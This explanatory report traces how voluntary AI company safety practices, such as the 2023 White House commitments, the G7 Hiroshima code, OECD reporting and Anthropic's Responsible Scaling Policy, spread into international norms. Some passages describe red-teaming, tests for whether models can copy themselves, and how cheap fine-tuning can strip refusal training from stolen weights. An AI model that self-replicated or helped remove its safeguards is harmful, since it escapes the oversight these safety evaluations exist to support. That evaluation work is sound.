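# How Voluntary Corporate AI Safety Practices Become International Norms

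## Company practices, international norms and the forums between them

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have adopted safety practices that no law required. They test models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and let outsiders examine their systems. Governments have copied some of these practices into summit declarations, codes of conduct and statutes. Other practices have stayed with one or two companies or disappeared.

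One company practice that spread internationally is the safety framework, a published policy on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published one called the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company would need stronger safeguards. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, lists new or revised frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

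Wildeford thinks safety rules usually develop this way. A company writes an internal policy, governments get several companies to make the same promise, the practice proves workable, and legislators may eventually require it. That account is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Anthropic's policy may have shaped what the companies promised in Seoul, or both may have come from somewhere else.

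### Practices, commitments, norms and laws

A practice is something that companies regularly do, such as publishing system cards. A system card is a document released with a model that reports the model's abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. A company can publish system cards for years without promising to continue. If it publicly promises to continue, and the promise is not legally binding, it has made a voluntary commitment.

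A norm is a shared expectation about how an actor of a given kind should behave, whether or not it is law. In the standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish norms from habits by the sense that people ought to act this way. The best evidence of that sense is how actors justify breaking a norm. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but took trouble to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against them. By the same reasoning, if a company releases a model without a system card and then publicly defends the delay, its defense is good evidence of a norm, even though the company has broken it. Publishing a card because customers like to read one is weaker evidence.

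Soft law consists of codes, declarations and guidelines that states or companies endorse but that no court can enforce. The Hiroshima code, which the G7 governments issued in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI, is soft law. The EU Code of Practice of 2025 is closer to binding law. Providers of general-purpose models choose whether to follow it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which binds them whether or not they follow the code.

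A technical standard is a specification that a standards body agrees on, detailed enough for someone to check whether a product or process meets it. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation assesses a company's safety claims. A standard for such audits would have to specify what the auditor may see and how to record it. Standards are voluntary until a contract or a statute refers to them. Law is what courts and regulators can enforce. Codification means writing an existing practice into a law, an official code or a technical standard.

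Practices don't have to go through these forms in order. Courts can give a practice legal weight without legislation, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that a voluntary safety measure could become a standard for judging companies in lawsuits once it is common enough in the industry. A company that never promised anything might then be held liable for falling short of what its competitors had promised.

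### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into three stages. The first, emergence, depends on norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations who try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty to protect the wounded and those who treat them. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and, eventually, government support.

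If enough governments agree to a norm, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt it because those governments have, even where nobody at home is asking for it. Their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. Many norms never reach the final stage, internalisation, when people stop arguing about the norm and professions routinely teach it to newcomers. For example, few people today debate whether army medics deserve protection.

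A norm rarely moves from emergence to cascade before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states gave women the vote in the eighty-odd years to 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why this shift happens or a way to predict it. They add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. For example, a ban on land mines needs the support of the countries that make them.

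Both ideas are useful for AI, and both show how easily a count of signatures can mislead. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) tracked the declarations that governments endorsed at four AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a text with 15 references to AI safety. In Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed one with 14. In Paris in 2025, the references fell to six while the number of countries rose to just under 60. In New Delhi in February 2026, 92 countries, well over a third of the UN's 193 members, signed a declaration that referred to "secure and trusted AI" and did not contain the word "safety". Word counts are crude, but it would be a mistake to read the growing list of signatories as a cascade towards the norms of Bletchley.

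The critical states for a norm about frontier AI are probably the United States and China, which hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration but signed the one in New Delhi. The land mine ban spread without American support, so a norm can survive the absence of one critical state, but it is harder to see what a norm about frontier AI would achieve without either country.

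The model also fits companies imperfectly. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms for states, and they explain the actions of norm entrepreneurs mainly by empathy, altruism and belief, though they allow that many act on a new understanding of their own interests. An AI company that promotes its safety practice to governments may sincerely believe in it, but it also stands to gain if its rivals must take on a burden it already bears. The life cycle model gives no way to tell these motives apart.

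### Why governments and companies copy one another

Diffusion researchers study the narrower question of what, if anything, connects two governments' decisions when one adopts a policy soon after the other. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) assume by default that governments choose independently, and consider four possible connections as alternatives. They were writing about states, but the same four connections can link companies to one another and to governments.

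Coercion means that a stronger party changes a weaker party's incentives. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an end to government contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The order pressures companies to give up those limits, which are a voluntary practice. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, what they wanted and how the pressure reached the other party.

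Under competition, a party follows its rivals for fear of losing business to them. The obvious AI case is a company that shortens its safety tests because a competitor released a model sooner. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. If competition is the cause, the evidence should show that a party responds to its direct competitors more than to anyone else.

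Learning happens when the results of someone else's choice change a party's beliefs. A legislature has learned if it makes safety frameworks compulsory because it has already seen companies use them without trouble. The lesson may still be wrong or selective. One study that Simmons and her co-authors introduce found that rich countries acted on evidence that smaller public sectors helped growth but heavily discounted evidence that larger ones did.

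Emulation is copying what respected peers or experts favour without being able to judge whether it works. After the Bletchley summit, several governments, including that of the United States, followed Britain in setting up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. No institute yet had much of a record to learn from, so emulation seems a better description than learning. Emulation also tends to produce symbolic commitments. Many developing countries, for example, ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries.

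Simmons and colleagues concede that the four mechanisms overlap. Depending on how badly it needs the loan, a borrower may follow a powerful lender's advice because it feels threatened, because it finds the advice convincing, or because the advice is fashionable.

### How governments work through private bodies

Governments often lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a new technology, or the votes to pass them, so many work through somebody else. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways to do this. In delegation, a government grants authority to an agent and can take it back, as it does with a contractor. In orchestration, it enlists a voluntary intermediary that already shares its goal. It cannot give the intermediary orders, but it can steer it with money, guidance or public approval. The intermediary then tries to influence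 the people or firms whose conduct the government wants to change.

Orchestration appeals to bodies with weak powers and many potential vetoes, which describes most international organisations. Some member states of the World Health Organization wanted to keep sole control over reports of disease outbreaks, but the organisation built networks that spread outbreak information over the internet. Once the networks had proved useful against SARS, the states approved them. However, an orchestrator must choose partners for their willingness and may have to accept limited ability. Partners can also outgrow the orchestrator. European governments helped their banks become national champions in the 1990s, and two decades later many of those banks lobbied to move supervision from national capitals to the European level.

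Abbott and Snidal's *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010), an earlier study of private standards for labour, human rights and the environment, distinguishes directive from facilitative orchestration. Directive orchestration uses the state's authority, for example by attaching a legal benefit to a voluntary scheme, and the EU Code of Practice comes close to it. Facilitative orchestration relies on encouragement, as when a summit host gives companies a public occasion to make a promise.

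AI fits the model poorly in one respect, because a safety framework is a company's policy for itself, so the intermediary and the target are the same firm. Abbott and Snidal recognise such schemes, but note that some firms adopted largely symbolic codes to avert binding regulation and that critics exposed several as shams. A government that endorses a company's own code can therefore end up giving official approval to a weak one.

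### Who sits where

None of the forums in the table below can order an AI company to do anything. They differ in who belongs to them, what they produce and how companies gain access to them.

| Forum | Members | Powers | How companies take part | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, with the EU | Non-binding declarations and codes | Host's invitation | Multilateral |
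| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding declarations | Advice through a business group, the B20 | Multilateral |
| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income countries | Recommendations, data and reporting schemes; can also adopt decisions binding on members | Business advisory committee, expert groups | Multilateral |
| AI summits, Bletchley to New Delhi | Governments that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Host's invitation; companies sign separate promises | Mixed |
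| Network of AI safety institutes | Public bodies of ten founding members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU | Joint tests, shared methods | No membership; companies agree on access with individual institutes | Governmental, technical |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, some of them private | Voluntary technical standards | Employees draft as experts for national bodies | Mixed |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Annual report without policy prescriptions | No company seats; members disclose interests | Expert body |
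| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN member states | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | Accreditation and registration | State-run, mixed attendance |

A forum is multilateral in the strict sense when states are its members and take its decisions. The G7, the G20 and the OECD qualify, although the line is less clear in practice. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit in Évian as guests, and they discussed regulation with the leaders over a working lunch. The AI summits give companies a larger role, since they produce one text for governments and another for companies, such as the Seoul commitments and a set that 13 developers signed in New Delhi. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July 2026, goes further still by giving companies seats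 alongside heads of state. Its roughly 44 members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

The UN General Assembly established the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and summarise existing research. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The resolution bars UN staff from membership but not company employees.

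The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, which were fragmented and seldom tested for effectiveness. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports that the panel still concluded that the world needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards, which many readers would take for a recommendation.

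The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The Assembly had opened it to every member state, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. More than 1,000 other organisations also attended, including some from industry. In written consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. In AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business associations asked for supportive policy conditions and wider access to computing power and data.

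So far the Dialogue's only product is its co-chairs' summary. The second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, could matter more, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. No third session is yet certain; the Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies when it reviews its 2024 digital compact. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, points out that the panel warns that a few firms hold too much power over AI, while the UN's plans to spread the technology depend on investment and expertise from the private sector. A company may therefore have influence at the UN that lists of speakers don't show. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating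 new frameworks.

### Tracing a norm to its source

When a government text resembles an earlier company document, four kinds of evidence can help show whether the text came from that document. Norms are well suited to this kind of tracing because people have to argue for them, which leaves what Finnemore and Sikkink call "an extensive trail of communication".

The simplest test of whether a company practice was a source for an official text is whether the practice existed first. Publication dates are only a rough guide to this, since a company may show officials a policy months before the public sees it, and officials may circulate drafts just as early. Passing the test shows only that the practice could have been a source.

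Shared wording can be stronger evidence, depending on the words. Companies published a Frontier Safety Framework, a Frontier AI Framework, a Frontier Governance Framework and a Frontier Model Safety Framework around the time of the Paris summit, and those titles don't show who copied whom. An unusual phrase or an arbitrary number is better evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to choose it independently. Differences in wording also matter. If a company wrote that it "will" do something and a code uses "should" for the same practice, the practice has spread in a weaker form.

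A citation shows that drafters knew of a company document, but not how much they took from it, since officials also cite companies to win their support. A missing citation is weak evidence that the document had no influence, because diplomats have good reasons not to credit a single firm.

The remaining test is whether the same people worked on more than one of the documents. When Mediterranean governments tried to clean up their sea, ecologists persuaded them to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, who then promoted their own norms from inside. In AI, Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts that the British government commissioned, and co-chairs the UN panel. Such overlaps show that ideas could have spread from one group to another, but whether they did has to be checked in the texts. Because Bengio is an academic, ideas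 could also have spread through him without any company's involvement.

A practice can do well on several of these tests without being the source, for example because the company and the government both drew on something else. The review article *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence, so two parties that react separately to the same report or scare do not count. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that Chinese AI law contains the risk categories of the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. A company framework with those three headings would look much like Chinese law even if it had not influenced it. Researchers can check for a shared source by looking for details that the company and the government have in common but the outside source lacks.

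The other rival explanation is that government pressure came first. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to adopt a code before they have to, and officials who later endorse the code may be endorsing an idea that began with government. Speeches, requests and draft bills from before the company acted could show whether this happened. The evidence on Anthropic's policy is mixed. Anthropic was one of seven companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, two months before it published the policy. The policy came before the Seoul commitments, as a company origin would require, but after a government had started asking companies for commitments.

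## The 2023 White House commitments, the G7 code and the OECD reporting framework

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments about their most powerful AI models. Three months later the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code, which contains whole clauses from the White House text. In 2025 the OECD began collecting reports from companies on how they follow the code. From the first document to the last, the promises came to cover more subjects and more kinds of organisation but became much weaker.

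### The eight commitments

The companies acted partly at the White House's urging. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House published the July commitments as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

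The first commitment concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards. The third concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The table lists all eight commitments, with the matching action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

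| White House commitment, July 2023 | Matching action in the Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with company staff and outsiders | 1 |
| 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6 |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 7 |
| 6. Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | 3 |
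| 7. Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | 8 |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 9 |
| No direct counterpart | 5. Publish policies for managing risk |
| No direct counterpart | 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards |
| No direct counterpart | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property |

Some companies were already doing several of these things. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and described their work in a system card. The White House text refers to companies' "existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Companies also had a commercial reason to guard their weights. The second commitment probably meant a bigger change, since companies would have to tell competitors and governments about dangers. Five days after the announcement,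 four of the seven companies launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly to share good practice.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien identified two important gaps in the commitments. Companies promised to red-team their models, but the text does not specify what they should do if the results are bad. It also does not specify when a company should let the public download a model's weights. The seven companies disagreed about this. Meta had released the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant to do so.

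The scope was also narrow. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model already released. A company behind the frontier could have kept releasing new models that were all out of scope. In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them competed at the frontier, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

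Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this did not undo the companies' promises.

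### From the White House to the G7

The G7 started the Hiroshima process in May 2023, two months before the White House announcement. Its leaders at first asked ministers only to discuss generative AI, on topics such as governance, copyright and disinformation. In July the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". It also consulted 20 countries about the commitments, including the other six G7 members. The United States may therefore have helped turn the discussions into a code, although other members may have wanted one already.

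The evidence on the wording is much stronger, because the two texts share phrases unusual enough to point to copying. Both call for a programme to detect insider threats that is "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both propose "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, and both add that some hacking abilities "might be appropriate to include in a system" because they are useful for defence.

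The White House text also fairly clearly came first. The Hiroshima code is guidance from governments and contains no company commitments, yet one passage mentions "Organizations making these commitments", most likely a leftover from a document in which companies did make them. The G7 did not credit the White House and presented the code as building on the OECD's AI Principles. But Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on commitments such as those made in July and extending them beyond the United States.

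None of this shows that companies wrote the White House text, but at least one company had already had a model tested for one of the dangers it lists. The list includes the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate", and the G7 kept that word, including the quotation marks. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, test whether the model could do this. The idea for the test may have come from the Alignment Research Center.

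The G7 addressed its code to universities, charities and public bodies as well as companies, and extended it to an AI system's whole life, from design to use. However, no company signed it in the way that 16 signed the White House commitments, so an organisation that ignores the code has broken no promise. The G7 governments "call on" organisations to follow the actions, many of which apply only "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible".

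Canada issued its own code in 2023, the Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems. Wang and colleagues list accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness among its subjects. It covers companies that manage generative AI systems as well as those that develop them, and companies sign it, as they did the White House commitments. OpenText (2026), a Canadian software company and one of the first signatories, said that joining the OECD reporting framework connected its domestic commitment to norms across the G7. Companies may therefore treat the codes as one set of expectations, even though the texts differ.

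### Red-teaming in three documents

The White House text commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming" for every major public release within scope. Testers must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as discrimination. Companies also promise to publish the results of the tests they use to judge a model's "fitness for deployment".

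The Hiroshima code mentions red-teaming only as an example of the methods organisations should combine in their "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". It adds several dangers to the list: nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democracy and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Organisations should also test systems at several points in their life. They should then take "appropriate mitigation to address identified risks", which partly fills the first gap that Ee and O'Brien found. But the code omits the promise to red-team every major release, and organisations need to consider the listed dangers only "as appropriate".

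The G7 also replaced "fitness for deployment" with the clumsier "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". The same phrase appears in the first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, where organisations must describe how they conduct "testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to assess this fitness. They must also state whether they use independent outside experts and whether their public documents include red-teaming results.

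The OECD framework omits the list of dangers and instead asks each organisation how it defines and classifies risks, so a company can answer every question without mentioning biological weapons or self-replication. A question is also weaker than a promise, since "we don't do this" is an acceptable answer. But the White House set up no system for companies to report on what they had done, whereas a company that fills in the OECD questionnaire has to put answers on record that outsiders can compare with its conduct.

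### How the OECD reporting framework works

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 gave this task to the OECD in 2024. Companies contributed to the design, and the OECD's *G7 reporting framework* describes the OECD's work as "informed by leading AI developers". Companies and other organisations tested a draft that summer, and the OECD launched the framework in February 2025.

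Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it comes from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments) or a country that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk assessment, security, research and social benefits. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name.

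The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that OECD staff verify that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation attests that they are accurate. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report or failing to report for more than a year. A journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to discover an inaccuracy before the OECD could act on it.

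*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is based on the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people in the AI field and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered a whole company and others combined company policy with details of particular models, which made them hard to compare. Organisations described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked. Developers of the largest models could have answered in the most detail, but they often remained vague or linked to documents they had already published.

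The OECD (2025) had drawn a more favourable conclusion from the first 20 reports, finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing. But it relied on what those organisations wrote about themselves, and Bogen and colleagues' criticisms apply to the same reports. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the organisations, they heard objections to a proposed system for ranking or scoring the reports.

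On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework at an industry event alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. According to a guide for participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), it keeps the seven sections but changes some questions and adds multiple-choice answers. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI now each answer different questions. The OECD (2026) wanted to make reporting easier for small firms and to cover newer technology such as AI agents. The changes should make reports easier to compare, which was one of Bogen and colleagues' main requests, but the OECD still does not verify the reports.

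Participation has grown since the first round, which produced 25 reports. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called that number modest for a G7 project. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, including 35 reports in October and November. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had filed by 19 November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD expects a report every year, but nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had yet to file a second.

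The total of 44 organisations is a poor measure of how far the code has spread among frontier developers, because it includes the Paris transport operator RATP, a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies. Of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported at least once. Meta and Inflection have not, and no Chinese company appears on the list.

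### The Évian summit

The G7 leaders met in Évian less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0. AI was a major topic, but the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues observed. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

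The leaders did call for some safety practices, mostly to protect children. They wanted companies to build safety into their products from the start, adapt chatbots' language to the user's age and work together against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Tanner and colleagues add that the leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, which is also one of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions. The leaders therefore addressed some of the same subjects as the code without using it.

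The process has continued since the summit. All 35 of the 2026 reports appeared after it, and a reporting scheme can run for years without leaders mentioning it. The G7 Research Group also found that digital matters made up a smaller share of the summit's commitments than the 47% recorded in 2025, largely because wars and economic problems took up much of the agenda. Still, a voluntary scheme depends on governments to encourage participation. Bogen and colleagues had suggested that governments favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts or funding. That seems less likely for a scheme that leaders leave out of their own statements.

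### Whether companies kept their White House promises

The best evidence on compliance concerns the original commitments. In a study presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the material each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

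The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. (The abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version gives an overall average of 54%, but the scores of these two groups and Apple average 53.3%.)

The two-month difference in signing dates is unlikely to explain such a gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, and the scores support this explanation. The six highest-scoring companies all signed in July and were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 36.7%, about the same as several companies in the second group. The commitments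 may have matched what leading developers were already inclined to do, while requiring more change from other companies.

Companies scored highest on the promise about marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks, which raised the average. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

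Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but this cannot be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the top score, meeting two of the three indicators, so Amazon and Google can have met at most one each. The total is therefore at most eight of a possible 48 points, or 17%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for all the kinds of danger in the White House text. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI safety institute access to their models. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which seems plausible because companies want customers to know what their products can do.

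A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security might score zero because it revealed little about it for fear of helping thieves. The study could also miss documents that companies had removed or made hard to find on their websites.

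Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some promises were so vague that almost any activity could count. A company can also raise its score by publishing more without becoming safer.

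The study does not establish what companies would have done without the commitments, so it cannot show whether signing them changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did to keep it. The OECD reports come close to this, but Bogen and colleagues found that most did not clearly separate practices already in use from those still being planned or piloted.

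## Company safety frameworks and their spread to Seoul and China

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to look for dangerous abilities in their models but not to take any particular action if they found one. Safety frameworks were meant to fill that gap. A small nonprofit worked out the idea, Anthropic adopted it in September 2023, and the British and South Korean governments then persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of their own at the Seoul summit. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one. Nine were American and none was Chinese, although three Chinese companies had made the same promise.

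### How a framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a danger, decides what level of ability in a model would create it, tests its models for that ability, and specifies the safeguards it must have in place if a model reaches that level. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said regular tests are needed because AI improves at a fairly predictable rate overall, but nobody can predict when a model will gain a particular skill. He compared this to making cars when any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost.

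The first version of Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). A biological attack could qualify if the attacker learned from a model how to make the weapon.

Anthropic then sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covers plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. An ASL-2 model might provide facts about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of this comparison so that no company could excuse a dangerous model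 by pointing to a rival's. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

Someone who steals a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Anthropic therefore counted a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% as much as its original training could bring it to that level, even if the model had been trained to refuse such requests.

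Anthropic promised to run tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improved methods, so it rises with better methods as well as with more chips. Anthropic also wanted a sixfold margin between the effective compute at which a model would fail the tests and the level at which it would become dangerous. Suppose those levels are 10 and 60 units. A model that passes a test at 9 units will face the next one at 36 and fail it before becoming dangerous. If the danger began at 30, the model could become dangerous between the two tests.

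Anthropic had not yet finished its tests for biological weapons. It planned to ask biosecurity experts which attackers and methods mattered most, which abilities would help those attackers, and what test results would reveal those abilities. It also still had to judge for itself what counted as a substantial increase in risk. Its threshold for models that can copy themselves was much more exact. The company listed sample tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

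Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that terrorists or criminal hackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It promised to pause training if a model set off the alarm before this security was ready. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, it had to withstand at least dozens of hours of attacks by leading experts on each subject without revealing information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to monitor use automatically, keep records for at least 30 days and fix newly found weaknesses quickly. A company that wanted to publish the weights of such a model would have to test it in that form too, and Anthropic doubted that any model could pass, since users might remove the safeguards.

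Anthropic did not define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. Biosafety levels are based on germs that already exist, whereas nobody had built an ASL-3 or ASL-4 model. Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The team later became the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good policy should contain: limits beyond which further development is unsafe, the protections a company needs, tests for early warning signs, a planned response, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its promises.

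ARC Evals probably originated the idea of responsible scaling, although Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with the approach when it announced the policy, and a company has little reason to give away credit for its own idea. Governments were also involved early. Anthropic acknowledged "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States, and ARC Evals pointed to a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary.

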